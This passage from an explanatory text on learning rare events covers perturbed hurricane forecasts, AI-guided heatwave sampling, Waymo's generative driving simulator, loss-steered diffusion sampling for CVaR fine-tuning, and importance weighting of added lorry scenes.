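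Their main example was Fiona, a 2022 hurricane that moved north to Canada. They searched for a small change to the atmosphere's starting state that would produce very low pressure near Sandy's landfall point 48 hours later. Each of 1,000 steps ran the forecast, calculated how the outcome depended on the starting state, and adjusted that state. A penalty kept the changes small. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona reached Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. In the altered one, it turned west and deepened to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The same method turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms of 922 to 936 hPa.

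Like Wasserstein DRO, the search looks for a worse outcome and penalizes changes to the starting case. But it alters the weather two days earlier, and the equations turn that small change into a very different storm. The outside knowledge comes from the physics and from the researchers' decision to look for a storm like Sandy.

The storm's intensity depends on the penalty, which the researchers call arbitrary. Without it, Fiona's pressure fell to 896 hPa, and with ten times the standard penalty it fell only to 950 hPa. The model is also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. The real Fiona's pressure was about 930 to 935 hPa during those two days, much lower than in the unaltered forecast. When Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting state on two finer versions of the model, the storm was slightly weaker, at 927 and 929 hPa, but in nearly the same place.

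None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to the altered Fiona, which suggests that the outcome was very unlikely. But the method gives no probability for these storms, so developers who add them to a training set need another source for their importance weights. Hakim and Agrawal propose testing whether AI weather models can learn from data with controlled numbers of these storms, which would be a natural follow-up to the cyclone deletion experiment.

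In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated extreme week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest and estimated their probabilities. They ran 400 parallel simulations of a summer on PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. At set times, a fast AI model trained on 100 years of PlaSim data forecast which simulations were heading towards a heatwave. The method duplicated those simulations and ended others. Weights correct the probabilities for this selection, so if one simulation becomes four equal copies, each counts a quarter as much.

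With 400 simulations, the estimates matched those from a reference set of 50,000 ordinary simulations, even for heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. An ordinary set of 400 was accurate only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often. Applying extreme value theory to such a set gave ranges that included the right answer but were up to four times as wide. The AI model alone gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur once in a few decades, but it ranked the simulations well enough to guide the search, and PlaSim simulated the heatwaves.

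For events that occur once in 10,000 years, the method produced examples over 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. The gain in the precision of the probabilities was smaller in France, where it peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. These probabilities describe PlaSim's climate, so an event that PlaSim simulates too rarely would get too little weight in training. Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how well PlaSim's extremes match real ones. They suggest using the simulated extremes to train and test AI weather models.

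### Simulating rare driving situations

Driving is harder to simulate because no set of equations describes everything that can appear on a road. Waymo (2026) presented a simulator that generates matching camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light. Its demonstrations include a tornado, a reckless driver leaving the road, and a flooded street with floating furniture.

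Waymo says most driving simulators learn only from recordings made on roads, according to Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo instead adapted Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive worlds. In The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo attributes Genie 3's knowledge to training on a very large and varied set of videos. The simulator's training data may therefore include an elephant on the road even if Waymo's fleet never recorded one. Waymo uses the generated worlds to train its driving system on unusual situations, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

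A convincing video is weak evidence that a car trained on it will learn to respond correctly. A general video model may show floating furniture realistically but not reproduce how it drifts when a car pushes water towards it, or how wet wood reflects a laser. If simulated lorries share a small visual flaw, the car may learn to brake for the flaw. A generated scene also doesn't include the right response, so someone has to define it through a rule, a human driver's choice or a penalty for collisions.

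### Generating samples the model handles badly

Developers can also direct a generator towards a model's weaknesses. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Generating Informative Samples for Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Downstream Tasks*, presented such a method for CVaR training at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They use a diffusion model that generates cases x with probability p(x), and steer it, without retraining, towards

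q(x) proportional to loss(x) × p(x),

where the loss is that of an already trained model. An importance weight of p(x)/q(x), which equals the average loss divided by the loss on x, then preserves the original objective.

In the driving example, each kind of situation would appear in proportion to its share of the total loss. Animals would make up 6.8% of the generated scenes instead of 0.1%, and each of those scenes would have an importance weight of 0.058/4.0, or about 0.015. Using the squared loss instead, as Kim and colleagues did in their second experiment, would raise the animals' share to 76%. If the generator gives overturned lorries a probability of zero, their share is zero in both cases.

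The first experiment was a small prediction task using three clusters of points with probabilities of 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%. Kim and colleagues trained a model on 200 points, then fine-tuned it on 200 generated ones. After fine-tuning with CVaR on steered samples, the average loss over the worst 1% of cases was 0.072, compared with 0.352 for CVaR on unsteered samples and 0.355 for ERM. Results with the unsteered samples varied widely between runs.

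A sample of 200 points has an 82% chance of missing the rarest cluster. The generator could still supply points from that cluster because it used the exact formula for the true distribution. The experiment shows that steering works when the generator already covers the rare cases, but it gives no evidence that a generator fitted to the same 200 points could produce rare cases missing from that sample.

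In the second experiment, a network compressed measurements of wireless signals. The diffusion model had learned from 80,000 examples from a radio simulator, covering eight kinds of environment. Compared with the other CVaR method and with ERM, steered samples reduced the loss over the worst 1% by about 5% but made no difference over the worst 20%. Some steered samples had larger losses than any of 80,000 ordinary ones, though they were probably harder versions of familiar signals. Flaws in generated samples can also cause large losses, and steering towards high loss will favour those flawed samples too.

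### Can a generator add a new kind of event?

The two-worlds argument also applies to a generator fitted only to the driving sample. Its output depends only on the 10,000 recordings and on random numbers, so the generator and the driving model together count as another training method. If the sample contains no lorry, the two worlds give the same generator, the same artificial scenes and the same final model, however many scenes are generated.

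Such a generator can still be useful for new combinations. If fog and animals occur independently, an animal in fog has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one. A generator that has learned how fog changes the look of other objects may draw a convincing deer in fog. This relies on the same kind of assumption as compositional risk minimisation, and that assumption could fail if, for example, deer behave differently in fog.

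If the recordings show lorries in traffic, a generator might even produce something like an overturned lorry by rotating an upright one. It might also produce a lorry floating above the road, and nothing in the data would show which of the two can happen. Someone who knows has to choose between them, so the outside knowledge comes from that person's judgement.

### Collecting real cases

Real recordings avoid the errors of simulation and can show which of the two worlds is real, but recordings that contain the rare event are hard to find. At a rate of one lorry per 50,000 situations, finding 30 lorries means searching about 1.5 million situations, far too many for people to review.

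Developers can program the cars to select which situations to save, much as Waymo's engineers used automatic criteria to search their driving logs. Suppose a detector catches 80% of overturned lorries and falsely flags one in 1,000 other situations. Out of 1.5 million situations, it saves about 24 with overturned lorries and 1,500 false alarms. Reviewers can check these in a few days.

The six lorries it misses are probably not typical. A detector trained on pictures of lorries in daylight tends to miss dark, distant or partly hidden ones, which are also the ones a car is most likely to hit. A rule that saves every episode of hard braking similarly leaves out cases where neither the car nor the driver noticed anything. Developers who find lorries through police reports may get recordings made after warning lights and cones are in place, and a car could learn to stop for the cones rather than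 the lorry. Combining several ways of finding cases reduces these distortions, because each misses different cases.

Collection also works only for events that happen somewhere the developers can record, so it cannot supply the Australian fleet with a moose.

### Writing scenarios by hand

People can describe events that no fleet has recorded. An engineer who has read about the fatal Californian crash can write "an overturned lorry blocks the road at 2:30 in the morning" and use a simulator or a test track to turn the description into training cases. Genie 3 builds its worlds from text prompts, so trying a new description now takes little effort.

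A list of scenarios reflects what its writers have seen, read or imagined. They may describe a lorry lying across the lanes with its roof towards the car but never think of one with its dark underside towards the car. They will probably also overestimate dramatic hazards, such as tornadoes, compared with dull ones, such as a mattress on the road. Writers with similar training will tend to leave out the same things.

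Developers can estimate the share of incidents their list of scenarios misses by comparing it with incidents that occur after they finish it. If three of the next 20 incidents fit no scenario, the list misses about 15% of incidents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 38%. Developers learn little from this check about hazards too rare to appear among 20 incidents, but the writers can add the three new scenarios to the list and look for others like them.

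### Weighting the added events

Once lorries are in the training data, their weight matters again. Suppose the developers add 100 simulated lorry scenes to the 10,000 recordings, and the model's loss on each simulated scene is 10.

| Weight of each lorry scene | Meaning | Lorries' share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | True frequency, 1 in 50,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 | Plain average over the enlarged data | 63% |
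| 2 | True frequency, with each error doing 1,000 times as much harm | 77% |

At their true frequency, the lorries have almost no influence, just as the animals had little influence under ERM. If they are added without weights, their influence is large and depends on how many scenes were simulated. With 1,000 simulated scenes instead of 100, lorries would account for 94% of the total loss, even though they would be no more common on the road. Importance weights make it possible to give the model more examples to learn from without changing how much the event counts.

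CVaR needs the same care. At α = 1%, the worst 101 of the 10,100 examples are the 100 lorry scenes and one animal, so nearly all the weight goes to simulated data. This helps if the simulation is good, but scenes with errors that the model cannot fit will stay in the tail and displace the real animals, as wrong labels did in an earlier example. Developers can limit the damage by including the importance weights when they calculate CVaR. The lorry scenes, weighted to their true frequency, then take up only 0.2% of the tail.

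Testing the car on the added scenes cannot show whether what it learned from them carries over to real roads, because the simulator's flaws would affect both training and testing. Real recordings are a better test. If the developers keep 30 real lorry recordings out of training and the car responds correctly to all of them, then by the rule of three its error rate on similar lorries is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.
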